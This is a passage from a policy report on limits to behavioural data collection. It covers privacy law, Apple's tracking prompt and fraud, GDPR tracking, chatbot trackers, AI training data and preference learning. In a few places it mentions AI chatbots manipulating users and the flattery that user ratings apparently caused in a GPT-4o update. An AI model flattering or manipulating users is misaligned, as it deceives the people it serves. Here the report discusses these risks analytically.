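Congress could also weaken existing limits by preempting, or overriding, state laws. The SECURE Data Act would preempt all state laws related to its provisions. Pallone said this would end Maryland's ban on selling sensitive data and Californians' right to have all brokers delete their data with a single request. Supporters reply that differing state rules confuse businesses and that people in 28 states have no protection. A strong federal law could address both complaints, but this bill's minimization test is weaker than Maryland's. For the KIDS Act, House negotiators agreed on a compromise in which federal law would set a minimum and states could go further.

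In December 2025, President Trump signed an executive order seeking to preempt existing state AI laws and stop new ones, according to JD Supra's *New York Governor Signs Four AI-Related Bills; Vetoes Health Data Privacy Bill*. An executive order can't repeal a state law, so the administration has to persuade Congress or a court to act, or pressure states through federal funding. California and New York kept passing AI laws throughout 2026. Limits on data collection also face opposition within the states. New York Governor Hochul vetoed a bill to protect health data.

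The midterm elections in November 2026 make broad preemption less likely. From January 2027, Democrats will hold at least 259 of the 435 House seats and 56 of the 100 Senate seats, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Any federal bill that hasn't become law by then will lapse, including the SECURE Data Act, the GUARDIAN Act and the KIDS Act. Democrats criticized the SECURE Data Act as too weak, so a new privacy bill may look more like the ADPPA. But they will still need Republican support to get the 60 votes most Senate bills require, and Trump can veto what passes. Democrats also haven't decided whether a special committee will handle AI.

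Lau and colleagues think states may move faster. Democrats won full control of six more state governments, and many candidates had promised to address digital surveillance. Democrats also won the attorney general's office in five states, including Georgia and Iowa, which enacted chatbot laws in 2026. Most chatbot bills leave enforcement to attorneys general, so these results could change how states enforce existing laws even where legislators pass no new ones.

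## What happened when data collection was cut

Most American limits on behavioral data are too new for their effects to be known. The GDPR's effects are hard to isolate because it applied to nearly everyone in Europe from the same day. In 2021, Apple began requiring iPhone apps to ask permission before tracking users across other companies' apps and websites. The effects of this change are easier to isolate because it didn't apply to Android phones. Complaints about financial fraud then fell in places with more iPhones relative to places with fewer.

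### Apple's tracking prompt

Every iPhone has an advertising identifier, a number that apps could once read without asking. All the apps on a phone had access to the same number, so a data broker could connect what someone did in a weather app with what they bought in a shopping app. Since April 26, 2021, each app has had to ask for permission to read the number, and may not ask again if the person refuses. By March 2022, 17% of iPhone users had agreed.

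The working paper *Consumer Surveillance and Financial Fraud* (Bian, Pagel and colleagues, 2023, revised August 2025) used this change to test whether less tracking leads to less fraud. The researchers estimated the share of iPhones in each American zip code, which averaged 46%, from location data showing what kinds of phones people carried into shops and banks. They then counted complaints to the federal Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) from January 2019 to June 2022.

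The study uses difference-in-differences, a method that compares how much places change rather than their levels. Suppose two neighborhoods each had 100 fraud complaints a month before the prompt. In Northside 40% of phones are iPhones, and in Southside 50%. A year later Northside has 120 complaints a month and Southside has 113. Complaints have risen in both, but Southside has about 6% fewer than it would have had if they had risen as fast as in Northside.

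For thousands of zip codes at once, the comparison becomes

complaints per resident = exp(a + c + β × iPhone share × after)

The term a is a constant for each zip code, which accounts for permanent differences between zip codes. The term c is a constant for each county in each month, which accounts for local events such as a factory closing. "After" is 1 from May 2021 and 0 before, so β measures the extra change in places with more iPhones.

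A zip code whose iPhone share was 10 percentage points higher had 6.1% fewer complaints after the prompt than it otherwise would have had. This is a relative decline, and total complaints were still rising.

The comparison is valid only if the places would have followed parallel trends without the prompt, as they did before April 2021. The gap opened within two months and was larger when Bian and colleagues extended the data to the end of 2024. But iPhone owners tend to be richer and better educated, and the pandemic affected rich and poor areas differently. When the researchers adjusted for age, gender, education, income and unemployment, the effect shrank by up to half. The pandemic relief payments of 2020 produced no similar gap.

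Criminals might also have switched from iPhone users to Android users, which would make fraud rates differ between places without reducing fraud overall. If they had switched to victims in the same neighborhood, the effect should have been largest where there were many Android users, but it was largest where most phones were iPhones. The researchers concede that they can't fully account for such shifts.

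### The reverse case

If less tracking reduces fraud, more tracking should increase it. Bian and colleagues tested this using Congress's repeal of broadband privacy rules in March 2017. The rules would have required internet providers to get consent before using or sharing sensitive information such as browsing histories. They had never taken full effect, but providers had expected them since 2015.

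The researchers scored each large provider by how many types of data its apps collected, then identified the zip codes that depended most on the heaviest collectors. After the repeal, complaints rose by 3.9% to 5.7% for each standard deviation (a typical difference between zip codes) of this dependence. There was no such gap before the repeal. A second score, based on how many outside data-sharing tools the apps contained, gave similar results.

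This makes it less likely that the iPhone result is an accident of the pandemic or of who buys iPhones. It is weaker evidence in other respects. The repeal removed a threat of regulation rather than a rule in force. The score for data collection comes from the privacy labels in Apple's App Store, which did not exist until December 2020, so using it requires assuming that the providers that collected the most data then also did so in 2017.

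### Which complaints fell, and what criminals discussed

Tracking should matter for some kinds of fraud but not others, and the complaints fit this pattern. The keywords in the table include "theft," "identity" and "data breach." Consumer Sentinel is a larger database of fraud and consumer complaints from many agencies and companies.

| Complaints | Change after the prompt, for a 10-point higher iPhone share |
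|---|---|
| CFPB, all | −6.1% |
| CFPB, credit reporting | −5.5% |
| CFPB, debt collection | −5.7% |
| CFPB, student loans and mortgages | No significant change |
| Identity theft reports with a keyword | −7.2% |
| Identity theft reports without one | 0.0% |
| Consumer Sentinel, all | −1.1% |
| Consumer Sentinel, with a keyword | −2.7% |

Bian and colleagues also found that financial firms with a mobile app became less likely to suffer a data breach or similar incident in a given month, compared with financial firms that had no app. The drop was 4.9 percentage points, about half the usual rate. Incidents unrelated to data practices, such as lost devices, did not change significantly.

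The evidence on criminals comes from 38 forums, many of them on the dark web. Posts about Apple devices fell by more than 30% relative to posts about drugs, weapons and human trafficking, which depend little on phone data. Posts about identity theft and stolen financial data fell by less. Prices for stolen phone and financial data rose, as they would if less were for sale. The researchers treat this evidence as indicative only, since criminals may have moved their discussions somewhere less visible.

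They estimate that the prompt prevents roughly $274 million in fraud losses a year. The calculation starts from the $6 billion in losses that Americans reported in 2021, and uses the 1.1% decline from Consumer Sentinel. About half of American phones are iPhones, which is five steps of 10 points, and 83% of their users refused tracking:

0.011 × 5 × 0.83 × $6 billion ≈ $274 million

The 83% factor arguably doesn't belong in the formula, because the 1.1% decline already reflects that some iPhone users allowed tracking. Without it, the result would be $330 million. Scaling up a difference between zip codes to the whole country is a more serious source of uncertainty, especially if some criminals moved on to Android users elsewhere. The estimate could also be too low, because many victims never report their losses.

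### How much of this is manipulation

Much of the fraud in these complaints is identity theft. Someone who opens a credit card in another person's name needs that person's birth date and bank details, but doesn't have to persuade them of anything. The study therefore supports the argument that data can't be stolen if nobody collected it, but provides much less evidence about whether people became harder to manipulate.

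Some fraud works by manipulation, and data helps with that too. Bian and colleagues describe Epsilon, a data broker that sold lists of financially vulnerable people to fraud rings running sweepstakes, astrology and psychic scams. Criminals can use such lists to choose whom to approach, and the persuasion experiments with chatbots did not measure that advantage. But the complaint data doesn't separate people who were talked into paying from people whose accounts were emptied, so we can't use it to estimate how much the prompt reduced the first kind of fraud.

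The study also did not involve advanced AI. Its results probably apply best to criminals who use AI, because a language model can write a convincing message to anyone but can't by itself supply a list of people who have recently fallen for a scam. They apply poorly to a chatbot run by a lawful company. Apple's prompt made it harder for companies to link records about a person across apps, but it did not stop an app from recording what people do inside it. A person who refuses tracking in a chatbot's app still gives the chatbot the entire conversation.

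### Whether the GDPR reduced tracking

When the GDPR took effect in May 2018, many websites removed some of their trackers, which are pieces of outside code that report visits to advertising or analytics companies. *Privacy and Market Concentration* (Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg, 2023) followed more than 27,000 sites and found that, a week after the GDPR took effect, they were using 15% fewer outside technology companies for European visitors. The reduction had disappeared by the end of the year.

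Tracking was also growing elsewhere, so the law may have had an effect despite the rebound. *The Impact of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) on Online Tracking* (2024) compares publishers affected by the law with a control group.

| Average trackers per publisher | Year before the GDPR | May 2018 to December 2019 | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Affected by the GDPR | 16.6 | 22.8 | 6.2 |
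| Control group | 9.3 | 19.4 | 10.1 |

By the same reasoning as in the iPhone study, the law prevented about four trackers per publisher. The effect looks larger in percentage terms, because trackers more than doubled in the control group but rose by 37% in the affected group. On either measure, the GDPR slowed the growth of tracking but did not stop it. In 2025, about three-quarters of web pages still had at least one tracker from another company, according to HTTP Archive, a project that regularly scans the web.

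The number of trackers is also an imperfect measure of how much companies know. *Global Web, Local Privacy?* (2026), a review of research on tracking, reports that companies shared fewer identifiers with one another after the GDPR but that the structure of the industry hardly changed. The law may have made the largest companies more dominant. Johnson and colleagues found that websites were more likely to drop small trackers than large ones, which increased the share held by Google and Facebook, although this effect also faded within the year. Reducing sharing between companies offers less protection against manipulation by AI if the companies that keep the records are also among the leading developers of AI.

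The share of people who refuse tracking seems to depend heavily on how companies ask. In *The Effect of Privacy Regulation on the Data Industry*, Aridor, Che and Salz (2023) studied a company that collected data for online travel agencies. After the GDPR, it could observe about 12.5% fewer consumers, which suggests that about one in eight had opted out. On iPhones, where Apple wrote a uniform question and tracking was off unless people agreed, 83% stayed untracked. The two figures measure different things, but that alone probably doesn't explain such a large gap.

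Partial limits on data collection may not weaken prediction. In the travel data, the company's predictions of what people would do did not become significantly worse after some people left. Those who remained were easier to follow over time, because some of those who left had been deleting their cookies and reappearing as apparent newcomers.

TechSpot's *Clicking reject cookies might not actually do anything* reports an audit by webXray, a company that examines online tracking, which found that 55% of sites set cookies after users had declined them. Pressure from a regulator can improve compliance. In *Our action on cookies gives 40 million people greater control online*, the ICO, Britain's data protection regulator, says that 979 of the country's 1,000 most popular websites passed its checks, 564 of them after it had intervened. The checks covered advertising cookies and whether rejecting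 them was as easy as accepting them, but not what a site learns from its own visitors, which for a chatbot is the most revealing information.

### Feeds without predictions

Studies of trackers measure what companies collect, while experiments with social media feeds come closer to measuring what happens to people's opinions. *How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior in an Election Campaign?* (Guess, Malhotra and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment conducted with Meta during the 2020 American election. The usual Facebook and Instagram feeds rank posts by predicting from past behavior how each person will react. For three months, the researchers instead gave thousands of consenting users a feed that showed the newest posts first.

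People with the chronological feed spent much less time on the platforms. They saw more political posts and more posts from untrustworthy sources, and on Facebook they saw uncivil language less often. Surveys found no significant change in how polarized they were or how much they knew about politics. Critics later pointed out that Meta had made emergency changes to its usual feed around the election to reduce misinformation, so the comparison may not apply to ordinary times.

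The ranking system's main aim was to hold people's attention, and it became much less successful at this when it stopped using predictions about them. The change had no effect on their political attitudes, which nobody had designed the system to influence. That result is therefore weak evidence about an AI system that uses similar data to persuade people.

In *The Political Effects of X's Feed Algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) assigned American X users to the algorithmic or the chronological feed for seven weeks in 2023. Switching the algorithm on moved some political opinions to the right, but switching it off did not move them back. This seems to be partly because the algorithm led people to follow conservative activists, and they kept following them after it was switched off. Studies that remove personalization from people who have used it for years may therefore understate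 its effect on them.

In both experiments the platforms kept collecting data, so the experiments only tested a limit on using it. The researchers also assigned people to a feed, whereas under the DSA people must choose the unprofiled one. Bits of Freedom, a Dutch digital-rights group, complained that Facebook and Instagram kept returning people to the profiled feed after they had chosen the unprofiled one. In October 2025 an Amsterdam court ordered Meta to make the choice last, and Meta said it would appeal. If an app keeps undoing the choice, the legal right achieves less than the experiments suggest.

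The closest chatbot equivalent of a chronological feed is probably a chatbot without memory or a user profile. It can still ask questions and adapt to the answers, whereas a chronological feed can't respond to the reader. Removing stored data would therefore probably reduce a chatbot's influence less than a feed's.

### Refusing cookies on a chatbot's website

Chatbot companies have put common web trackers on their own sites. Oliveira, Sanchez and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt like a Butterfly, Sting like a Tracker*, examined ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Copilot, Grok, DeepSeek, Perplexity, Le Chat and Meta AI. In May 2026 they held scripted conversations about health in browsers and Android apps, and recorded which other companies received data. They repeated the browser conversations after accepting cookies, after rejecting them and after ignoring the banner.

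All nine services contacted at least one advertising or tracking company. Six of the nine websites and three of the eight Android apps passed on something from the conversation, such as its web address, its title or the user's words. A title alone can reveal a diagnosis. MacSouverain's *Ton IA parle aux régies pub, coupe son micro* (2026), an article on a French privacy blog, gives the example of a conversation that Grok titled "Early Parkinson's Disease Symptoms." Grok, Gemini and Le Chat sent conversation titles to trackers, often with an identifier that could link the title to an existing advertising profile.

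*6 of 9 AI chatbots pass chat titles or links to trackers* (Rijo, 2026) reports that 80.8% of third-party services stayed active after cookies were refused. This probably means 21 of the 26 advertising and tracking services found on the chatbots' websites, since 21/26 rounds to 80.8%. The figure doesn't measure how much data the services receive or how sensitive it is. One of the 26 is OneTrust, which supplies consent banners and so has a reason to load regardless of the visitor's choice.

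The effect of refusing data collection varied by chatbot. On Claude's website, refusing stopped Anthropic from forwarding data about users' actions to 11 advertising platforms, including Facebook and TikTok. But Intercom, which runs the support window, still received the conversation's web address and the user's email, because Anthropic classifies Intercom as necessary. On Grok's website, refusing stopped the transfers to Meta and TikTok. Perplexity still sent the conversation's web address and the user's email to Datadog, a company that monitors software performance. Le Chat offered no way to refuse.

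*KI-Chats geben Gesprächsdaten an Tracker weiter* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that on four of the nine services, trackers kept collecting data after users refused, and that paying for an account made no clear difference. The Android apps had no cookie banner, so anyone who accepted the terms of use also accepted the tracking. Refusal therefore kept conversations out of advertising profiles more effectively than the 80.8% figure suggests, but only on some services and only in the browser.

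Grok's conversations were public by default, so anyone who had a conversation's address could read all of it. The researchers planted test links in Grok conversations, and visitors from 14 countries opened them 70 times. People or programs were therefore following links from the conversations, but the test didn't identify them. Zahn notes in *ChatGPT, Claude, Grok* that the researchers have no evidence that the advertising companies read any conversations. The researchers also ran each combination of settings only once and only in Spain, where European law applies, so users elsewhere may see different behavior.

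Two other studies suggest the problem extends beyond these nine services. *Penny for Your Prompts* (2026) examined 42 chatbot platforms and also found conversation data going to analytics, advertising and tracking services. *Tracking Conversations* (2026) found outside companies' code on 17 of the 20 most popular chatbots. It also found that private chat modes worked much better than refusing cookies did in the Madrid study. A few chatbots still contacted outside companies in private sessions, but they sent nothing that identified the user or revealed what the user had written.

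Private modes and cookie refusals mainly limit what other companies learn. They could weaken an advertiser's profile of someone who has asked a chatbot about Parkinson's disease, and perhaps make the AI that chooses the advertiser's next message less effective. They do not limit what the chatbot itself reads. Other settings determine whether the chatbot company keeps the conversation or trains on it.

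## What limits cost in AI capability and product quality

A chatbot company loses little when users refuse cookies, because it still gets the conversation. Stricter limits on behavioral data would make shops and social media worse at guessing what people want, might slow the improvement of AI models, and would leave the people who look for fraud and manipulation with less evidence. Researchers have measured the losses to shops and advertisers in detail, but they know much less about the other losses.

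### A day without personal data at Alibaba

*The Value of Personal Data in Internet Commerce* (Sun, Yuan and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment with 555,800 customers of Alibaba, the Chinese online marketplace. Three of the five authors worked for Alibaba. On an ordinary day in the summer of 2019, the homepage recommended products to half of these customers as usual, based on their demographics and past browsing, clicks and purchases. For the other half, the algorithm could use only information about products and sellers, so it mostly recommended whatever was popular. Customers in this second group clicked on 1.1% of the recommended products they saw, compared with 4.5% in the first group, and spent 81% less on recommended products.

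The shop as a whole lost far less than 81%, because customers could still search. *How Recommendation Affects Customer Search* (Yuan, Chen and colleagues, 2023) examined recommendations and search in the same experiment. The last row of the table adds the figures for the two channels.

| Average sales per customer, in the study's units | With personal data | Without personal data | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
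| Through recommendations | 1.36 | 0.26 | −81% |
| Through search | 9.11 | 9.69 | +6% |
| Both | 10.47 | 9.95 | −5% |

The increase in search sales is uncertain, so the total loss could be anywhere from roughly nothing to about 11%. A limit harms search less because customers type in what they want. Chatbot users do the same, so a ban on stored profiles would probably harm a chatbot less than it would a feed.

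According to CKGSB (2024), Sun's business school, small and medium-sized sellers lost 90% of their homepage sales, compared with 79% for leading sellers. The number of different products on the homepage fell from 4 million to about 280,000, and the top 1,000 took up 90% of the space. USC Marshall's *The Value of Personal Data in Internet Commerce* (2023) reports that purchases fell most among women, newcomers to the site and people from smaller cities and towns.

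A lost sale costs the seller money but doesn't always harm the customer. In the gloss model, data also helps a platform sell people things they later regret buying. The experiment recorded clicks and purchases, not whether customers were happy with what they bought. It also showed that recommendations can create demand without personal data. The unpersonalized homepage displayed more than four times as many groceries and pieces of furniture as the personalized one, and customers then searched for more of both, even those who had shown little interest in them before.

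The experiment lasted only one day. Under a permanent ban, Alibaba could make its search bar more prominent or ask customers what they like, which would reduce the loss. But customers who found the homepage dull might visit less often.

### What Apple's prompt cost advertisers and app makers

Wernerfelt, Tuchman and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating the Value of Offsite Tracking Data to Advertisers*, used experiments on Meta to estimate the value of data from outside the platform, the kind that Apple's prompt restricted. They calculate that without this data, the median cost of gaining a customer would rise 31%, from $38.16 to $49.93. BFI's *Estimating the Value of Offsite Data to Advertisers on Meta* (2022), a summary from a University of Chicago research institute, lists two of the four authors as Meta employees. One of them still worked at Meta when the article appeared.

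Aridor, Che and colleagues (2025) found in *Evaluating the Impact of Privacy Regulation on E-Commerce Firms* that, after the prompt, people became 37% less likely to click on the Meta ads that relied most on outside data. Online shops that had depended heavily on Meta earned 8% to 40% less than shops that had depended on it less, and small shops bore most of the loss. The 8% to 40% range compares shops with one another, so it doesn't show how much total sales fell, since some customers may have bought from a competitor. In an earlier draft, Aridor and colleagues found that the shops mainly lost new customers, not existing ones. One author worked for Grips Intelligence, which supplied some of the data.

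Publishers, the companies whose apps and websites carry the ads, also seemed to lose money at first. *Economic Impact of Opt-in versus Opt-out Requirements for Personal Data Usage* (Kraft, Skiera and Koschella, 2023) found that the trackable share of American ad traffic on Apple devices fell from 73% to 18%, and that advertisers paid 51% more to reach someone they could track. From these figures, the researchers calculated that publishers' ad revenue from Apple users fell by 21%. Koschella runs an advertising technology company.

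Such losses may not last. Kircher, Grossman and colleagues (2026), in *Privacy Interventions and Publishers’ Revenues*, studied an earlier restriction, Apple's blocking of other companies' cookies in all iPhone browsers from September 2020. They analyzed 100,000 ad displays a month until the autumn of 2021. The payment per ad on iPhones fell and then recovered. It rose for a while on desktop computers, where advertisers could still track most people. The study doesn't cover publishers' total revenue.

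App makers adapted too. Cheyre, Leyden and colleagues found that the number of apps dipped but quickly rebounded, with no meaningful change in users' engagement or ratings (*Did Apple's App Tracking Transparency Framework Harm the App Ecosystem?*, 2023, revised June 2026). A 2026 study by the economist Reinhold Kesler found that the prompt raised the share of apps with an upfront price by only 0.07 percentage points, according to the trade news site PPC Land.

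These losses may have been small partly because the limit did not prevent much data collection. *Goodbye Tracking?* (2022) found that many apps still collected enough details about a phone to recognize it without Apple's identifier, a technique called fingerprinting. Kesler found that apps later disclosed collecting more data linked to identified users. Among apps that survived until 2025, the share rose from 10.4% to 24.1%, though some of the increase may reflect more apps filling in Apple's privacy labels.

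A limit that is harder to get around can do more harm to a product. Kircher and colleagues cite research on YouTube's decision to stop targeting ads at children, after which creators made considerably fewer videos for them. The harm also depends on the kind of data being limited. *The Economic Value of User Tracking for Publishers* finds that publishers gain most from recognizing a user, and only a little from the user's browsing history. A ban on keeping those histories would make profiles less detailed and might cost publishers little.

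### Which stages of AI training use people's chats

General AI capability depends much less obviously on behavioral data than advertising does. Most of the material developers use to train a language model doesn't have to come from its users.

| Source of training material | What the model learns from it | Does it require users' chats or reactions? |
|---|---|---|
| Public and licensed text | Language, facts and general knowledge of people | No, though it includes public posts |
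| Answers and ratings from paid experts | How to follow instructions and answer well | No |
| Synthetic data, which other models generate | More examples of a chosen skill | No, unless developers base it on users' chats |
| Tasks with checkable answers | How to solve problems in mathematics and programming | No |
| Users' chats and ratings | What people ask for and which answers they like | Yes |

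In mathematics, a program can check every step of a formal proof and reward the model if the proof is correct, without any data on whether users liked the proof or returned to the website. Models' recent advances in mathematics therefore probably depended little on records of users' behavior, although the models also learned from mathematical discussions that people had posted online. A rule that removed public posts from training could reduce mathematical ability much more than one that protected private chats.

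Programming is a less clear case. Automated tests can check whether a program works, but they may not show whether it does what the customer wanted or whether another programmer could maintain it. A record of a coding session shows which of the AI's suggestions a programmer kept, rewrote or threw away, and AI developers can learn from those choices.

Anthropic's policies give some indication of how much chats matter. Open Terms Archive's *Claude.ai switches to opt-out consent model for personal data usage* (Wheeler, 2025) records that Anthropic used to train on consumers' chats only if they had opted in. Since September 2025, it has trained on them unless consumers opt out. Heise's *Opt-out required* reports that the change also covers coding sessions and that Anthropic's competitors were already training on chats. The other five developers that King and colleagues examined in 2025 also appeared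 to train on chats by default, though they may have changed their policies since.

According to Stuff (2025), a technology news site, Anthropic told users that their data would help future models improve at "coding, analysis, and reasoning." But Anthropic had already built models that competed with those of companies training on chats by default. A company therefore did not need to train on consumer chats at large scale to build a leading model in 2025, though the chats may have become useful as other sources of data ran short.

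A developer could measure the benefit of training on users' chats by training two otherwise identical models, one with the chats and one without. This would be expensive, and a company that profits from the data has little reason to publish the result. More user data doesn't always improve a product. For example, user ratings probably contributed to the flattery that led OpenAI to withdraw an update to GPT-4o.

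CIPL (2025), a think tank at the law firm Hunton Andrews Kurth, argues that strict limits could make AI less effective, because developers often can't tell in advance which data will matter. Taken alone, this argument would justify keeping almost anything. CIPL's own test for whether data is necessary is stricter, since developers have to consider what happens when they use less data and whether the benefits of more data level off. CIPL also notes that developers of a hiring system may need data on race and gender to check for discrimination. That is a good reason to collect those facts, but not to record everything applicants do online.

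### Safety work that needs real conversations

Some safety work requires records of what people do. A single request for a polite letter from a bank looks harmless. To notice that a thousand similar requests from newly opened accounts look like a scam, a company must be able to compare the accounts. But keeping more records to catch fraud also leaves more for criminals to steal, which is a serious drawback given that fraud complaints fell after Apple's tracking prompt.

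Limits on data collection can also make it harder to help people in distress. A chatbot can respond to a message about suicide without any stored data. But to notice that someone has become steadily more isolated over two months, the company needs some record of those months, which would also be a profile of a vulnerable person.

Measuring how often a chatbot manipulates people takes less data than finding every case. At the rate of severe risk that Sharma and colleagues found for false beliefs, 0.076%, researchers would need a random sample of about 130,000 conversations to find 100 cases:

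100 ÷ 0.00076 ≈ 132,000

A company whose chatbot has a hundred million conversations a day could keep about 0.13% of one day's conversations, delete the rest, and still estimate how common the problem was. It would need larger samples to study small groups of users or follow changes over time. To stop individual scammers, it would have to check every conversation, though it wouldn't have to keep them all.

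Companies' exceptions for safety can be broader than this. ConductAtlas' *Anthropic Claude · Claude.ai Terms of Service* notes that even after a user opts out, Anthropic may train on conversations that it flags for safety review. The company says this data makes its detection of harmful content more accurate, with fewer false alarms, but gives no figures in the statement that Stuff quotes. Anthropic may also train on a conversation if the user sends feedback about it, such as by rating an answer, even after opting out.

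### Keeping some of the benefit with less data

CIPL lists techniques that let companies use data while exposing less about individuals, but doesn't measure how much they reduce performance. Other evidence gives a rough idea of the reduction for some of them.

| Technique | What it costs | What could still help a manipulative system |
|---|---|---|
| Aggregation: keeping totals instead of individual records | Varies; at Alibaba, recommending by popularity cut homepage sales by 81% | Knowledge of what works on most people |
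| Short retention: deleting records after a few weeks | Slow changes become harder to detect | Whatever a model learned before the deletion |
| On-device processing: keeping data on the user's phone or computer | Smaller models, and less chance for the company to notice misuse | The profile on the device |
| Differential privacy: adding random noise to hide each person's contribution | Little for large totals, more for small groups and rare cases | General patterns in people's behavior |

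When people refused tracking at Apple's prompt, Meta used statistical estimates in place of data on whether they had bought something. Aridor and colleagues still measured a 37% fall in clicks, which shows that estimates are an imperfect substitute for individual records.

Anthropic keeps chats for five years if users allow training on them and for 30 days if they don't. Thirty days is long enough to investigate a scam from the previous week, but too short to find out whether a type of advice harms people after a year.

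Differential privacy has an exact definition. Suppose D and D′ are two sets of records that differ only in one person's data. A procedure M is differentially private if, for every set of possible results S,

P(M(D) ∈ S) ≤ e^ε × P(M(D′) ∈ S)

The smaller ε is, the less anyone can learn from the result about whether a particular person's data was included. With ε = 0.1, adding or removing one person's data changes the probability of any result by at most about 10.5%.

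For example, a company might want to publish how many conversations each day carry a severe risk of false beliefs. It counts at most ten conversations per person and adds enough noise for ε = 0.1. With a standard method, the noise has a standard deviation of about 141, which is about 0.2% of a true count of 76,000. For a small town with a true count of 50, the same noise would make the result useless.

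Training a model with differential privacy usually lowers accuracy more than publishing a total with it does, because the noise also hides patterns that only a few people show. Hiding these patterns could make a chatbot less likely to learn to exploit a small group. But differential privacy preserves patterns that many people share, so a company could protect every user's privacy in this sense and still train a model to flatter users in general.

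On-device processing has a similar weakness. A manipulative model on the phone could still read the person's messages, and it would be harder for anyone else to discover what the model was doing.

### Competition at home and abroad

Limits on data collection can strengthen companies that already have a lot of data. Aridor and colleagues found that after Apple introduced its tracking prompt, advertisers moved about 5 percentage points of their spending to Google, while small shops struggled to find new customers. A law that stopped new collection but let companies keep old records would also protect established firms, because start-ups could not gather the data their competitors already had.

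A company that writes the rules may also favor itself. For *ATT vs. Personalized Ads* (2024), Baviskar, Chowdhury and colleagues showed 11,000 iPhone users either the prompt Apple requires of other companies or the one it uses for its own ads. Only 13% said they would agree to the first, compared with 25% for the second. Two of the five authors worked for Meta. Apple has paid for research too, including a study that disputes that the prompt helped its own advertising business, according to 9to5Mac's *Apple-funded study claims App Store Search ads business doesn’t benefit* (2022). PPC Land reports that competition authorities fined Apple €150 million in France and about €99 million in Italy over the prompt. After a German investigation, Apple agreed in August 2026 to change it, according to Subscription Insider's *Apple to Change App Tracking Rules After German Probe*.

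Other limits could help smaller companies. A chatbot with a billion users collects far more reactions than a new competitor can, so a ban on training with those reactions would remove one of its advantages. A limit on keeping old records would likewise remove the advantage of having profiles built from them. Either rule would need enforcement, because companies can profit from breaking it. Kesler et al. (2025) found that about 40% of 852 apps did not follow their own stated practices on sharing device identifiers for advertising, and that those apps earned at least 10% more ad revenue as a result.

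Foreign competitors may face weaker rules. If people preferred a foreign app because its recommendations were better, a domestic limit could send customers and their data overseas. A country can reduce this risk by applying its law to every company that serves its residents, as the EU does with the GDPR. Foreign companies also face some limits at home. CIPL describes rules on data minimization in Brazil, India, Canada and Japan, and *The Value of Personal Data in Internet Commerce* mentions recent restrictions in China.

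Domestic law cannot stop a foreign developer from training on the behavior of people in its own country, and that developer might build a more persuasive model and use it on people in other countries. But allowing domestic companies to build equally persuasive models would not in itself protect anyone from the foreign one. Competition is a stronger reason to oppose limits when it concerns abilities such as programming and scientific research, where falling behind could weaken a country's economy and military. Those are also the areas where developers can most easily train on tasks with checkable answers instead of records of people's behavior.

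## What limits cost in learning human values

Limits on behavioral data could also make AI less safe. An AI system that serves people has to learn what they want, a task called value learning, and people can't write most of it down. Someone who asks a robot to clear the table doesn't think to tell it to keep the half-finished letter under the newspaper. People's behavior reveals many preferences they have never put into words, and companies already hold enormous records of that behavior. If AI systems make more and more decisions for people, a law that kept these records from developers might make the systems worse at manipulating people but also more likely to pursue the wrong goals.

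### Working backward from choices

Reinforcement learning starts with a reward and finds behavior that earns it. Inverse reinforcement learning starts with behavior and looks for a reward that would explain it. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, survey the method along with a very similar one from economics. People don't always pick the best option, so the usual formula assumes only that they pick better options more often:

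P(a) = exp(V(a)/σ) / Σ exp(V(b)/σ)

V(a) is the value of option a to the person, including its later consequences, and the sum runs over all the options. The number σ measures how erratic the person's choices are. With two options, the formula becomes

V(a) − V(b) = σ × ln(P(a)/P(b))

Suppose a commuter takes the riverside road on 73 days out of 100 and the highway on the other 27. If σ is 1, the riverside road is worth ln(73/27), or about 1, more to the commuter than the highway. If the riverside road takes ten minutes longer, something about it must be worth more to the commuter than those ten minutes. From many such choices, a system can estimate how much extra time a view or a quiet street is worth to the commuter, and use that to suggest routes in a city the commuter has never visited.

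This works well for routes. Rawat and Rust describe a study that used 110 million Google Maps trips and improved the quality of recommended routes by 16% to 24%. An earlier study correctly predicted nearly 80% of the paths that Pittsburgh taxi drivers took.

But we can learn only the ratio of the difference in value to σ from the record. A commuter who cares twice as much about the river but chooses twice as erratically leaves the same record. Different motives can also produce the same choices until circumstances change. Someone who avoids the highway may dislike the speed or the toll, and these motives would lead to different choices if the toll were removed. Rawat and Rust cite a proof that watching someone in two sufficiently different environments can determine their rewards, up to a constant, so a varied record can be more useful than a long one. However, the proof assumes we know how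 people turn their wants into choices.

### One record, two opposite sets of values

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) considers the case where that knowledge is missing. It treats behavior as the result of two hidden things, a person's values and a "planner" that turns those values into actions and includes all the person's biases and mistakes.

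In one example, Alice is playing poker against Bob. She has a full house, and the only hand that can beat hers is the two remaining tens. Bob has been betting very confidently. Alice calls, which ends the hand and gives the money to the winner. She might want to win the money, or to flatter Bob by letting him win.

| | Alice wants to win | Alice wants Bob to win |
|---|---|---|
| How she judges Bob's hand | By the cards: the chance that he holds both tens is 1 in 990 | By his confidence: he probably holds both tens |
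| What she expects if she calls | She wins | Bob wins |
| What she does | Calls | Calls |

Watching Alice in other games would help an ordinary observer decide, but Armstrong and Mindermann prove that even a complete record of someone's behavior is compatible with any values, given a suitable planner. If one set of values fits the record, so does the opposite set, combined with a planner that acts against those values. For example, someone who eats well, sleeps enough and looks after their children might want to be hungry, exhausted and alone, but consistently act against those wants.

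Scientists usually rule out such explanations by choosing the simplest one that fits. That doesn't work here, because reversing both the values and the planner makes the explanation hardly any longer. Some absurd explanations are simpler still, such as that people want exactly what they do and never make mistakes. Armstrong and Mindermann argue, though they don't prove, that the explanation we would find reasonable is more complicated, because it has to describe many biases and their strengths.

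Their result assumes that the AI already knows what the person would do in every situation, so more behavioral data can't solve the problem. The AI also needs what they call normative assumptions, such as what counts as a mistake. People share many of these, which is how a friend can tell that someone who keeps hitting the snooze button still wants to catch the train. An AI could plausibly learn some of them from what people say and write about their own and others' mistakes, without tracking anyone.

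Behavior is still useful evidence of what people value when we can assume they mostly know how to get what they want. That assumption is reasonable for commuting but much weaker for gambling, debt or late-night scrolling, where people often act against their own aims and a manipulator has the most to gain.

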